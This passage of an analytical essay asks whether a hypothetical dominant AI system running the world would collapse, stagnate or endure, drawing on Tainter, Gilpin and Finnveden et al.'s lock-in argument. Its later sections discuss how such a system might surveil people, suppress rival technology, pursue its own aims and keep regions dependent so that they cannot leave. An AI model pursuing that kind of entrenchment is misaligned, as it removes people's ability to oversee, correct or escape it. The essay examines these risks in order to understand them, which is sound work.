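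The physical part of the cost, such as inspectors' travel and police enforcement, matters more. If a fifth of an administrator's cost is physical, free thinking still leaves k at 0.2. That delays the fall in returns by 80 years if need grows at 2 percent a year, or by 8 years at 20 percent. Thinking at a hundredth of its old price would delay it almost as long, so further price cuts would add little.

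A fifth may even be too low. The later Roman Empire had about twenty soldiers for every civil servant. If both earned the same, having the civil servants work for free would have saved less than 5 percent of the payroll, and growth of 2 percent a year would have cancelled that saving in two or three years. In the British navy of 1967, officials and clerks made up about a quarter of everyone in the Admiralty table, and the same calculation gives about 15 years. These estimates are rough because soldiers and dockyard workers do some thinking too, but neither organisation spent most of its money on planning. AI that operated machines could also take over much of the physical work, though the machines would need steel and fuel.

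### Is thinking still getting cheaper?

So far, the price of thinking has fallen once and then stayed the same. If it starts falling again and keeps falling faster than the need for thinking grows, the cost of thinking will never become a limit.

The price of AI inference has recently fallen much faster than administration could plausibly grow. The research institute Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold of that to better algorithms. Even at 5-fold a year, the price of thinking would fall a hundredfold in less than three years.

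A decline this fast can't last very long, since twenty years of it would make thinking almost a hundred trillion times cheaper. But even ten years of it would make thinking about ten million times cheaper. If the price then stopped falling and the need for thinking kept growing by 20 percent a year, it would take another 80 years for that growth to cancel out the saving.

However, these are prices for work that an earlier model could already do. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that were more expensive to run. Tainter's argument is about new problems, which he expects to be harder than the ones a society has already solved. If the price of a given amount of thinking falls to a fifth each year, but each year's new problems need five times as much thinking, the society's spending on them stays the same.

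Planning an economy could be a problem of this kind. At the growth rate in Shalizi's formula, a plan with ten times as many variables takes about 3,000 times as much computing. The price of computing would have to fall 5-fold a year for five years before the larger plan cost no more than the smaller one did. If the computing needed grows only as n^2.37, as in the newer method, this would take a little over three years at the same rate. A system could also decide that the larger plan wasn't worth having, though it might not have that choice with a problem such as a drought or an epidemic.

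### Energy and materials

Tainter told McKenzie (2025), in *Fragile, impermanent things*, that we count the cost of complexity in money, but "the ultimate cost is energy". He thinks complexity seems free to us only because fossil fuels supply that energy, whereas a Roman farmer noticed every tax increase. AI could strengthen this illusion, since a person who asks a program for a forty-page report doesn't see the energy used to produce it.

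A machine administrator doesn't necessarily use less energy than a human one. A scribe who ate 2,000 calories a day ran on about 97 watts. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so it has to do the work of more than seven scribes to use less energy than their food contained, which it may well do. Modern officials use far more energy than their food contains, though. In a 2022 interview with Tainter on The Great Simplification, the host, Nate Hagens, put the average American's energy use outside the body at about 200,000 calories a day, or nearly 10 kilowatts. But most of this goes on homes, travel and goods, which people will still want after a machine has taken their jobs. Replacing an official saves the energy used by the office, not the full 10 kilowatts, and frees a person to do something else.

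*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity use. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the food energy humanity needs. Not all of it was for AI, because data centres also handle email, video and much else. The agency projects about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, or growth of nearly 15 percent a year. If data centres kept growing at that rate after 2030 while all electricity use grew by 3 percent a year, they would need the entire supply by the early 2060s. Their growth therefore has to slow within a few decades unless electricity production grows faster.

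Computers also depend on a great deal of complexity elsewhere. According to *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025), digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs several hundred million dollars. Chip production in Taiwan uses 15,000 tons of water a day, which has caused conflict with residents and farmers. Some of the complexity that AI removes from a ministry therefore reappears in mines and chip factories. The price of AI already includes the chips, so adding all of this to it would be double counting. But the price may leave out pollution, and some companies may be selling AI at a loss.

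A complicated supply chain can also fail because a single part is missing. Tainter told McKenzie about a photograph from the Covid pandemic of a vast car park full of new General Motors trucks, each complete except for one computer chip. Better planning might have secured a larger stock of chips beforehand, but it could not have finished the trucks without them.

In other cases thinking can replace physical work. When American forces landed in North Africa in November 1942, they brought 500,000 different kinds of item. Workers on the East Coast had loaded the ships haphazardly instead of putting what the troops needed first on top, so the troops had to unload nearly everything to find anything. Tainter told this story on The Great Simplification to explain the difference between a complicated system, which has many parts, and a complex one, whose parts are also organised. Organising the cargo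 would have added complexity but saved energy, because some planning would have spared the troops a great deal of lifting. A computer can plan how to load half a million kinds of item using very little energy.

Coal acts as an energy subsidy because it delivers more energy than miners use to dig it up. AI only uses energy, so it would act as a subsidy only if its decisions saved or produced more energy than it used. Better schedules for ships and power grids could easily do this, but a program that drafts increasingly long reports for other programs to summarise would not.

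### More administration because it is cheap

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect. Girard and colleagues think digital technology works the same way. Computers help a society organise itself more efficiently, and the society then becomes more complex.

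The use of AI has risen as its price has fallen. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. Part of the increase came from adding AI to services that people already used, such as search.

Artificial light shows that a rebound can be good for people even when it uses up the whole saving. According to *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, by Fouquet and Pearson (2006), the cost of light in the United Kingdom fell by a factor of more than 3,000 between 1800 and 2000, while use per person rose 6,500-fold, so spending per person roughly doubled. The extra light let people read after dark, and it took up a much smaller share of their income, which had risen 15-fold per person.

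Administration differs from light because the people who order it often don't pay for it. Suppose an AI system takes a few seconds to draft a fire-safety rule that requires every block of flats to have a second staircase. The staircases still need concrete and take up space. When rules took an official months to write, the time required put some limit on their number. Without that limit, a system needs some other reason to stop adding rules.

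Small burdens are also easy to overlook. Tainter calls growing complexity a "seductive process" because each step seems manageable to a society at the time, and the damage comes from the total. If one extra safety check adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a hospital, few people would object, but a thousand such checks would double the cost.

Tainter (2011) argued in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that conserving resources isn't enough, because new problems keep compelling societies to use more. He told McKenzie that a society may cut its consumption for a while, but something will eventually come up that requires those resources again. By this reasoning, whatever an AI system saved on clerks would go to the next drought or epidemic. The savings would still be useful, because a society that had spent everything on clerks would have nothing left for the drought.

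A dominant AI system could track the costs of its rules better than any government has. It could estimate how much each proposed rule would cost everyone it affected, add this to the cost of the existing rules, and reject any rule that would push the total over a fixed limit. It would also have to know what each rule was worth, which is harder to estimate. For example, the benefit of a fire-safety rule is the fires that don't happen because of it, and these can't be counted directly.

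### Switching copies off

Tainter thinks human societies hardly ever give up complexity voluntarily. He told McKenzie that even the Byzantines did so only because "their backs were to the wall". An AI system might give it up much more easily. The Admiralty's wartime officials had careers and pensions to protect when peace came. A system that started 20,000 copies of a program for an emergency could stop them the day the emergency ended, if it had not given them any interest in continuing.

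The network model suggests that this could matter more than cheap cognition. When members switched roles at random with a 2 percent chance per step, about half ended up as administrators, because labourers kept becoming administrators too. If instead only administrators switch, each with a 2 percent chance per step of becoming a labourer again, their number can't average more than about 50, because the society appoints at most one per step and, on average, one of every 50 returns to labour. With 50 administrators, output is about 1.17 per head, against about 0.5 when switching goes both ways. The society avoids collapse even with ordinary human administrators, each of whom takes a full labourer out of production.

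Making AI administrators cheaper also reduces the share that must be deleted. If each one costs a hundredth as much as a labourer, the society can support 9,900 of them, so it has to delete only about one in 9,900 per step to stay within its limit. A real system would choose which copies to delete rather than delete at random. But it would need to recognise the useless ones, and in the five-layer example even the fourth layer does some good, although it costs more than it brings in.

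Copies could also serve as a reserve. In the 2022 interview, Tainter said that about 30 percent of American oil capacity stood unused in 1940, so the country could fuel its war effort by opening valves. He worries that a society running on renewable energy couldn't increase its supply so quickly. An AI system with plenty of computers could switch copies from advertising to flood defences within minutes, while a government would have to train new officials. But the system couldn't produce more electricity or pumps that quickly.

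A dominant AI system would also have no officials who needed palaces or wanted bigger departments. If Kemp is right that extraction by elites makes societies collapse, this might be a greater advantage than being able to think with fewer resources. But the advantage depends on who controls the system. Its owners could take as large a share as any emperor, and they would no longer need to leave enough for the clerks and soldiers who kept emperors in power. A system that spent energy on its own aims would also look much like an extractive elite to the people living under it.

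The larger difficulty is that an office doesn't disappear when the AI copy that staffed it is deleted. Girard and colleagues describe ratchet effects, in which a society comes to depend on a technology so heavily that individuals find it hard to go back. Suppose an AI system licenses electricians. It can stop the program that issues the licences at any moment, but by then insurers will be asking for them and colleges will be preparing students for the exam. All of them would have to change at once, and some would lose money. Replacing human officials with AI would remove the officials' own interest in keeping the office, but not these outside interests.

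### Do large systems grow rigid?

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to doubt that an AI system could redesign itself at any time. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of computer copies of human brains, he discusses software rot. As engineers adapt a large program to new tasks, it becomes more complex and fragile, until starting again is easier than making another change. Hanson expects the same to happen to minds. The copies in his book become less flexible with experience, and younger ones eventually replace them.

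A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that changing one part of a system forces changes in m other parts on average, each of which forces a further m changes. If m is below 1, the total number of changes is

1 / (1 − m)

This is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 100 when m is 0.99. If m reaches 1, a single change can spread through the whole system. Every new connection between parts raises m a little, so a system can go for years without much trouble and then become almost impossible to change.

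Abundant thinking would help a lot with this if the parts were all software. A system that could rewrite a hundred programs in an hour could tolerate an m of 0.99. It could also build a complete replacement, run it beside the old version until the results matched, and then switch over. Fresh copies of a model don't have the habits that Hanson expects experience to produce. But they would still inherit the old records and the agreements that earlier copies had made, and they would have to find out which of the old system's oddities people relied on.

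Changing physical things is slower, although good planning can make it quick. In 1886, railway companies in the American South moved one rail about three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, so that northern trains could use it. They had agreed on the date months earlier and prepared much of the track beforehand. An AI system could do that kind of planning very cheaply, but thousands of workers still had to pull up the spikes, and the companies had to alter the wheels of their trains.

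Rigidity is therefore a weaker objection when applied to the system's own software than to the economy it runs. Hanson bases his argument mainly on programs that people wrote and maintained, and these may age as they do partly because one person can remember so little of a large program. Companies may be able to tell within a few years whether AI-maintained software ages more slowly.

### Research that feeds on itself

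None of these arguments removes the cost of building and powering things. To keep that cost from becoming a limit, a system would have to keep finding cheaper ways to do both, which requires research.

Whether AI could keep returns from falling depends partly on whether it is a single improvement or a way of making more of them. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes some innovations that raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. It contrasts these with general-purpose technologies and with inventions that improve the way people invent. If AI only replaced clerks, it would be like the first kind. Costs would fall, and the society would gain some years before its growing need for administration used up the savings.

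Tainter expects research to become less rewarding. He told McKenzie that keeping up the usual improvement in computer chips takes five times as many engineers as in the 1990s. In *The End of Invention?*, Gilbert quotes him as saying that our system of innovation is becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable". He prefaced this with "barring unforeseen developments", and AI researchers that are cheap to copy might be such a development. His figures count people rather than money, and five times as many engineers would cost no more in total if each cost a fifth as much.

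He has also discussed AI more directly, in The Puck's podcast interview *Complexity, Energy, and the Fragility of Modern Civilization* (2026), which covers whether AI and innovation could help the world grow out of its debts. According to the episode description, he argues that most solutions in the history of civilisation have been temporary and have delayed deeper problems instead of solving them. He takes this view of subsidies in general, and an AI that improved itself would be the hardest case for it.

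Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes b times as much research as the one before. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling lets them do twice as much of it per month. Each doubling therefore takes b/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| b | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
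| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Research has diminishing returns in all three rows, since each doubling of efficiency is harder than the last. Progress still speeds up in the first row, because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, that row implies infinite efficiency after four years, so a limit outside research would have to stop the growth.

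For computer chips, b was about 1.14. The 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and his colleagues found was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, progress would have sped up rapidly. But this ignores the chip factories, which have also become far more expensive and which programs can't build by thinking alone.

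Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at AI software, where factories matter less. They concluded, on thin evidence, that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. But AI researchers also need computing power to run their experiments, and this may become the new bottleneck. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested this with data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their analysis, more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The sample is too small to show which version is right.

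Better AI might even slow research down for a time. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model an AI that condenses existing knowledge for people to combine into new ideas. Condensing saves effort but can filter out information that later proves valuable. In their model, more efficient AI helps innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can reduce it in between. This result concerns AI that assists human researchers. A system that did its own research could keep the full records, but it would still have to guess which ones were worth rereading.

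Even very productive research may not reduce every cost. Electricity from large new solar plants became about 16 percent cheaper each year between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, spending on energy would keep falling even if the need for it grew by 2 percent a year. But Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023) found that output per construction worker in the United States was lower in 2020 than in 1970. If AI made everything cheaper as quickly as solar power, a growing administration could remain affordable for a very long time. If construction became no more productive, the 80-year estimate would be closer to the truth, and new offices and staircases would use up a growing share of what the system had saved on thinking.

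## Would a dominant AI system without rivals collapse, stagnate or endure?

Even if the returns to an AI administration fell, that alone would not make it collapse. Tainter argued in 1988 that what happens to a weakened society depends on its neighbours, and a dominant AI system would have none.

### Collapse and power vacuums

Peer polities are neighbouring states of similar strength that compete and copy one another. If one of them weakens, a neighbour takes its land and taxes its people, who change rulers but keep most of their organisation. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires lost territory this way for centuries. Tainter concludes that a society can collapse only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to take over.

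For the same reason, a state with peers can't safely simplify. The Maya cities kept fighting wars and building monuments because any city that stopped would have risked conquest. Tainter thinks this is why the cities collapsed within a few decades of each other, even though no single invader defeated them one by one.

He saw the modern world as one large group of peer states. Three things can now happen to a country that can't sustain its complexity. A neighbour can absorb it, a stronger state or an international lender can support it, or its own people can bear whatever burden the complexity imposes. He wrote that no nation can collapse alone any more, so the next collapse will be global.

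Somalia is a counterexample. Its central government fell in 1991, no neighbour annexed the country, and it had no effective national government for more than a decade. Perhaps neighbours take over a territory only when it is worth governing, which would fit Tainter's reasoning about returns.

Tainter also wrote that global travel had ended the isolated, dominant state. A dominant AI system would bring it back on a planetary scale, and would have only the last of the three options. Old Kingdom Egypt is a closer precedent than the Maya cities, because it had no neighbour of comparable strength when its central government broke down around 2200 BC. Tainter suggests that provincial lords had become more independent, that tax-exempt funeral endowments had reduced the king's income while he built more monuments, and that the Nile floods may have failed. The Mauryan Empire held almost the whole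 Indian subcontinent by 272 BC and was gone by 180 BC. Tainter offers both cases only as suggestions for research because the data are thin, but both states seem to have fallen without an equal rival.

### What rivals force a society to do

A system without rivals would save the cost of an arms race. That would have been an enormous saving for the later Roman Empire, which spent most of its revenue on the army. It would be much smaller today, since the world spent only about 2.5 percent of its output on armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If a society's other running costs took up 30 percent of its output and grew 2 percent a year faster than the economy, their growth would use up that saving in about four years.

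Rivals also give organizations a reason to cut waste. For nearly a century, iron ore mines around the Great Lakes of North America had no foreign competition in their local market. In the early 1980s, Brazilian mines began offering cheaper ore in Chicago. Output per worker in the American and Canadian mines had changed little for a decade, but the economist James Schmitz (2005) found that it then doubled within a few years, mostly because the mines changed their working practices. They could have made these changes earlier but had no pressing reason to.

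A dominant AI system could imitate this pressure by making its modules compete and closing the worst ones. But it would also choose how to measure success. If it rewarded hospitals for the number of patients they treated, every hospital might treat people who didn't need treatment, and there would be no foreign health service from which to learn a better way.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A system that covered the whole world could be as wasteful as the Soviet one without anyone having a better system to compare it with.

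### The rising cost of staying dominant

Dominant states have usually had challengers, and in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) Gilpin tries to explain the pattern of their decline. Dominance brings a state revenue, but the state has to pay for armies, allies and foreign aid. It expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. After that, the cost of keeping what it has tends to rise faster than its ability to pay.

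Gilpin divides a nation's income into protection, consumption and investment. As a society ages, protection and consumption take larger shares and leave less to invest. Meanwhile its advantages spread to other states, which catch up and eventually overtake it.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work. It assumes that an economy's growth rate is a fifth of the share of output it invests, minus 2 percentage points for wear and tear.

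| State | Protection | Consumption | Investment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, with rivals | 15% | 60% | 25% | 3% |
| Old, with rivals | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Old, without rivals | 5% | 70% | 25% | 3% |
| Older still, without rivals | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0% |

The old state grows again when it loses its rivals, but rising consumption can use up what it saves by no longer having them. For an AI system, consumption would include whatever it spends on its purposes, whether pensions and parks or computing for its own ends.

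Zero growth also matters less without rivals. Gilpin treats power as relative, so a state that stands still loses power when others grow. If no one else is growing, a stagnant system can stay in control for as long as it can maintain itself. By his argument, a system without challengers is more likely to stagnate than to lose power. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, a book of essays on Gilpin's work, asks whether the world is doomed to repeat the cycle of rise and decline. A dominant AI system would at least interrupt the cycle, because there would be no rival to replace it.

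A new challenger could still arise inside its territory, so the system might try to stop its technology from spreading. Finnveden and colleagues repeat an account of a similar policy in Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Historians dispute how far the guns disappeared. The policy became dangerous once outsiders with better weapons arrived, but a worldwide system would have no outsiders.

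A dominant AI system would have a different difficulty, because the technology that makes people productive could also help them compete with it. A region with its own chip factories and AI engineers, for example, could contribute more to the economy but could also build a rival system. Keeping those skills away from people would protect the dominant system but make the economy poorer.

### Would it keep a reserve?

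A society that has used up its reserves can collapse after a shock it would once have survived. A system without rivals could build up large reserves, because it wouldn't have to match anyone's army. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing copies of the software, along with everything needed to rebuild, in many places. They also suggest nuclear power or several years of stored energy, in case dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

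Whether the system would choose to do this depends on its estimate of the danger. Suppose a reserve uses 1 percent of output a year, and without it a rare shock would destroy the equivalent of 20 years' output. If the chance of a shock is 1 in 500 each year, the expected loss is 4 percent of output a year, so the reserve is worth keeping. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only 0.4 percent, so the reserve seems wasteful.

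Records often can't show which estimate is right. If the true chance of such a shock is 1 in 500 in any year, there is a 55 percent chance that 300 years of records contain none. A hundred separate governments would make different guesses and some would probably be prepared, whereas a single system that guessed wrong would leave everyone unprepared at once.

Replacing many independent economies with a single system can make each person safer while making total collapse more likely. If ten independent economies each had a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a single system had a 0.1 percent chance, the average person would be ten times safer under the single system. But the chance of all ten economies failing in the same year would be 1 in 10^20, while the single system would have almost a 10 percent chance of failing within a century, with nobody outside it left to help. This comparison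 overstates the advantage of having ten economies, because real economies trade with each other and fail together more often than independent ones would.

A computer attack could cause such a failure. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about violent threats to a dominant institution is whether centralised power would let one hack cause problems worldwide. A more decentralised world might contain the damage.

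### Would its parts leave?

The other route to collapse begins when parts of a society do better on their own. Gilpin quotes the economist Trout Rader's condition that an empire is stable only if no combination of its regions could get a higher return by breaking away.

An empire can produce more than its regions would alone and still be unable to divide the output so that no group of regions gains by leaving. Suppose each of three regions could produce 10 units alone, any two could produce 26 together, and all three produce 36. An equal split gives each region 12, more than it would have alone, but two regions that left together would have 13 each. No other split solves this, because giving every pair at least 26 takes a total of at least 39. To keep all three, the empire has to use force or control something the regions can't replace.

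Empires have used both force and rewards to keep their territories from breaking away. Rome gave provincial elites citizenship and a share in the benefits of empire, while Chinese governments kept cities as centres of administration so that they wouldn't become independent centres of trade. A dominant AI system could control the supply of chips or the software that runs the power grid, which would make it very hard to leave.

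Copies of a program that all served the same goal would have no reason to leave the system unless they came to interpret that goal differently. To prevent such conflicts, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having a central source interpret a complicated goal, with several interpreters settling their disagreements before anyone acts. This would help with differences of interpretation, but not with conflicts between modules that need the same electricity.

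People are more likely than copies of an AI system to want to leave. But a system that didn't depend on human work could ignore strikes and watch anyone who tried to organise a revolt. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent at least as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that rate, watching one person day and night would have cost about $87,600 a year, over six times the world's average income per head.

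They also say the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. At those rates, the bill would fall to $876, or about 6 percent of average income, in 8 to 26 years. They think a dominant institution would need to watch far less than this, mainly for powerful weapons and attempts to leave for space. Surveillance could be a burden at first, but it doesn't look expensive enough to bring a system down.

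### Could it stop growing?

Tainter thought that no modern country could choose to shrink its economy, because doing so would be like disarming alone. A dominant AI system without rivals could stop adding complexity wherever it liked. In the example of five layers of administration, it could stop after the third.

But some rulers have accepted falling returns even without pressure from rivals. The kings of the Third Dynasty of Ur, in Mesopotamia, extended irrigation onto poor land to produce as much as possible. An AI system could do the same if its goal was the largest total benefit, regardless of the resources used.

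New problems can also change the point at which it is best to stop adding complexity. But rivals cause many of the problems in Tainter's examples, such as the arms races of early modern Europe. A dominant system would still face droughts, epidemics, worn-out mines and accidents caused by its own complexity. It would need to respond to new problems less often than European kings did, so its complexity might grow more slowly.

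Stagnation could then become a danger in itself. Tainter saw one advantage in competition, because it might force countries to endure falling returns long enough to find a new source of energy. A system without rivals might not look for one. Gilpin observes that successful societies grow conservative and care more about keeping their privileges than taking risks. An AI system need not have this human failing, but it might avoid research because new ideas could change its goals.

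### The case for lasting millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* also makes the most detailed case that an AI-run institution could endure. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution using AGI could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They leave open whether anyone would do this.

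They call something "locked in" when its long-term future, previously uncertain, becomes much less so. *What is lock-in?* reports a narrower definition by Riedel, under which a singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time.

The argument has three steps. First, the institution has to preserve its goals. Written constitutions are short and people argue about what they mean, but an AI institution could store a whole mind that understood the goals and consult a fresh copy of it in difficult cases. It could also correct small storage errors by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a number has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent.

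Error correction gives good returns even for very long computations. By the estimate that Finnveden and colleagues use, a computation with w steps needs roughly w log w steps when it includes error correction. Going from 10^20 steps to 10^40 would therefore only double the extra work per step. If every part of a society's upkeep scaled this way, Tainter's problem of diminishing returns would hardly exist.

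The second step is to make sure that the AI systems keep pursuing the goals as they learn. Majority votes can't correct a mistake that all the copies share, so Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often, testing them in simulated emergencies, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. They admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. These safeguards also add roles, rules and levels of control, so making the institution more stable could make it more complex. Somebody would have to find out whether each extra layer of supervision was worth adding.

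The third step is to survive disasters and enemies. They cite an estimate that humanity faces a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century of extinction or permanent collapse from a natural disaster. At that rate, its chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would be about 37 percent. They expect an AI civilisation to do better, because it wouldn't catch human diseases or need crops.

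To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, though, an institution needs a total yearly risk of failure of no more than about 1 in 10 million, including from wars, accidents and its own mistakes. Confirming by observation that the risk was that low, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30 million years without a failure. So the argument depends on knowing every important way the institution could fail, and it hardly examines one possible way, Tainter's falling returns to complexity.

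Finnveden and colleagues discuss governing a whole world in two sentences and a footnote. They note that China governs nearly a fifth of the world's people, and they see no fundamental barrier to going further. The footnote adds that AI would make coordination easier, partly because one boss could be in several places at once. China is good evidence that a very large administration can work, but its present government dates only from 1949, so it is weak evidence on whether a society can keep supporting one for thousands of years.

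Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could survive on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. An institution that gave up growth and research would meet fewer new ideas that could change its goals, but it would also have fewer ways to respond when its mines ran out or an unfamiliar problem appeared. Stagnation is safest for a system that can recycle its materials and run on energy that doesn't run out. Finnveden and colleagues accept that stopping technological progress too early could limit an institution's ability to survive.

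### Objections to lock-in

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) replies to a version of the argument in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can be roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. He adds that software rots even though it doesn't die. He also doubts that one power would take over the world.

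*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, cites one finding that supports him on immortality. Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, so most evidently lose power for other reasons. However, an AI system could restart an earlier version of itself from a backup and ask whether it approves of what the system is doing, which no city or firm has been able to do with its founders. Such resets are a good way to deal with changing values, but they don't stop the surrounding economy from growing more complex.

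Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that decisions made this century could affect societies for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his own main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

Lock-in and collapse are also compatible, because a system can lose its complexity and keep its goals. A dominant system could lose most of its factories and power stations within a decade, and a surviving copy could still start again with the same goals. Copying the software would take minutes, though rebuilding the chip industry might take decades. Human empires rarely recover in this way, because the people who rebuild after a collapse have their own goals.

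### Would falling returns help the people?

If a dominant AI system treated people badly, falling returns would probably come too late to help them. Tainter writes that the effects of problem solving on sustainability may take decades or centuries to develop, and he thought the Romans and Maya endured falling returns for centuries before they collapsed.

Dominance might become irreversible long before diminishing returns weakened it. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) says that a global hegemon "seems reasonably likely" in the decades after AGI. He expects AGI to compress many of the relevant technological and political changes into years or decades. If a system secured its position in 20 years and diminishing returns took 200 years to weaken it, about seven generations would live under it in between. Thinking that uses few resources could delay the weakening by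 further decades or centuries.

In a faster economy, the system might reach the limit sooner because it would meet new problems faster. But it would probably secure its power faster too. MacAskill's timing depends on AGI causing explosive technological development, which falling returns to research could slow.

Falling returns would therefore help people most if they set in before the AI system's dominance was complete. In Gilpin's account, a state stops expanding when the next region would cost more to take and hold than it was worth. If an AI system reached that point while half the world was still independent, rivals would survive, and people could still move to places it didn't control. But this depends on control remaining expensive, and the falling price of surveillance suggests it might not.

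People in the past could also use a state's weakness to demand better treatment. Tainter noticed that participatory government emerged in ancient Greece, republican Rome and modern Europe, all clusters of competing states. Peasants there gained little by letting their state fail, because a similar one would have taken over. So they pressed for a larger say in decisions. In China's Warring States period, competition led to the idea that rulers had to govern well to keep their mandate.

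Those rulers needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. A system that used machines for all three could ignore such demands, even if its returns were falling. MacAskill imagines a regime that goes further and designs its future citizens to approve of it. People would be better off if they still controlled something the system needed, or if its goals gave them a vote it couldn't take away.

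Its collapse wouldn't necessarily free them either. Kemp argues that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse, but most of those people could farm. Tainter expected the collapse of an industrial society to cause an "overwhelming loss of life", because so many people can't produce their own food. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser was feeding about 48 percent of the world's population. If an AI system had run every farm and water plant for a century before it collapsed, perhaps hardly anyone would know how to restart them.

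The danger would be much smaller if the system could break up into regions able to survive on their own, as some empires have broken up into their former kingdoms. Each region would need its own food, power, water and engineers. But a region with all of these could also leave, so a system determined to stay dominant would have a reason to deny people the things they would need most if it failed.
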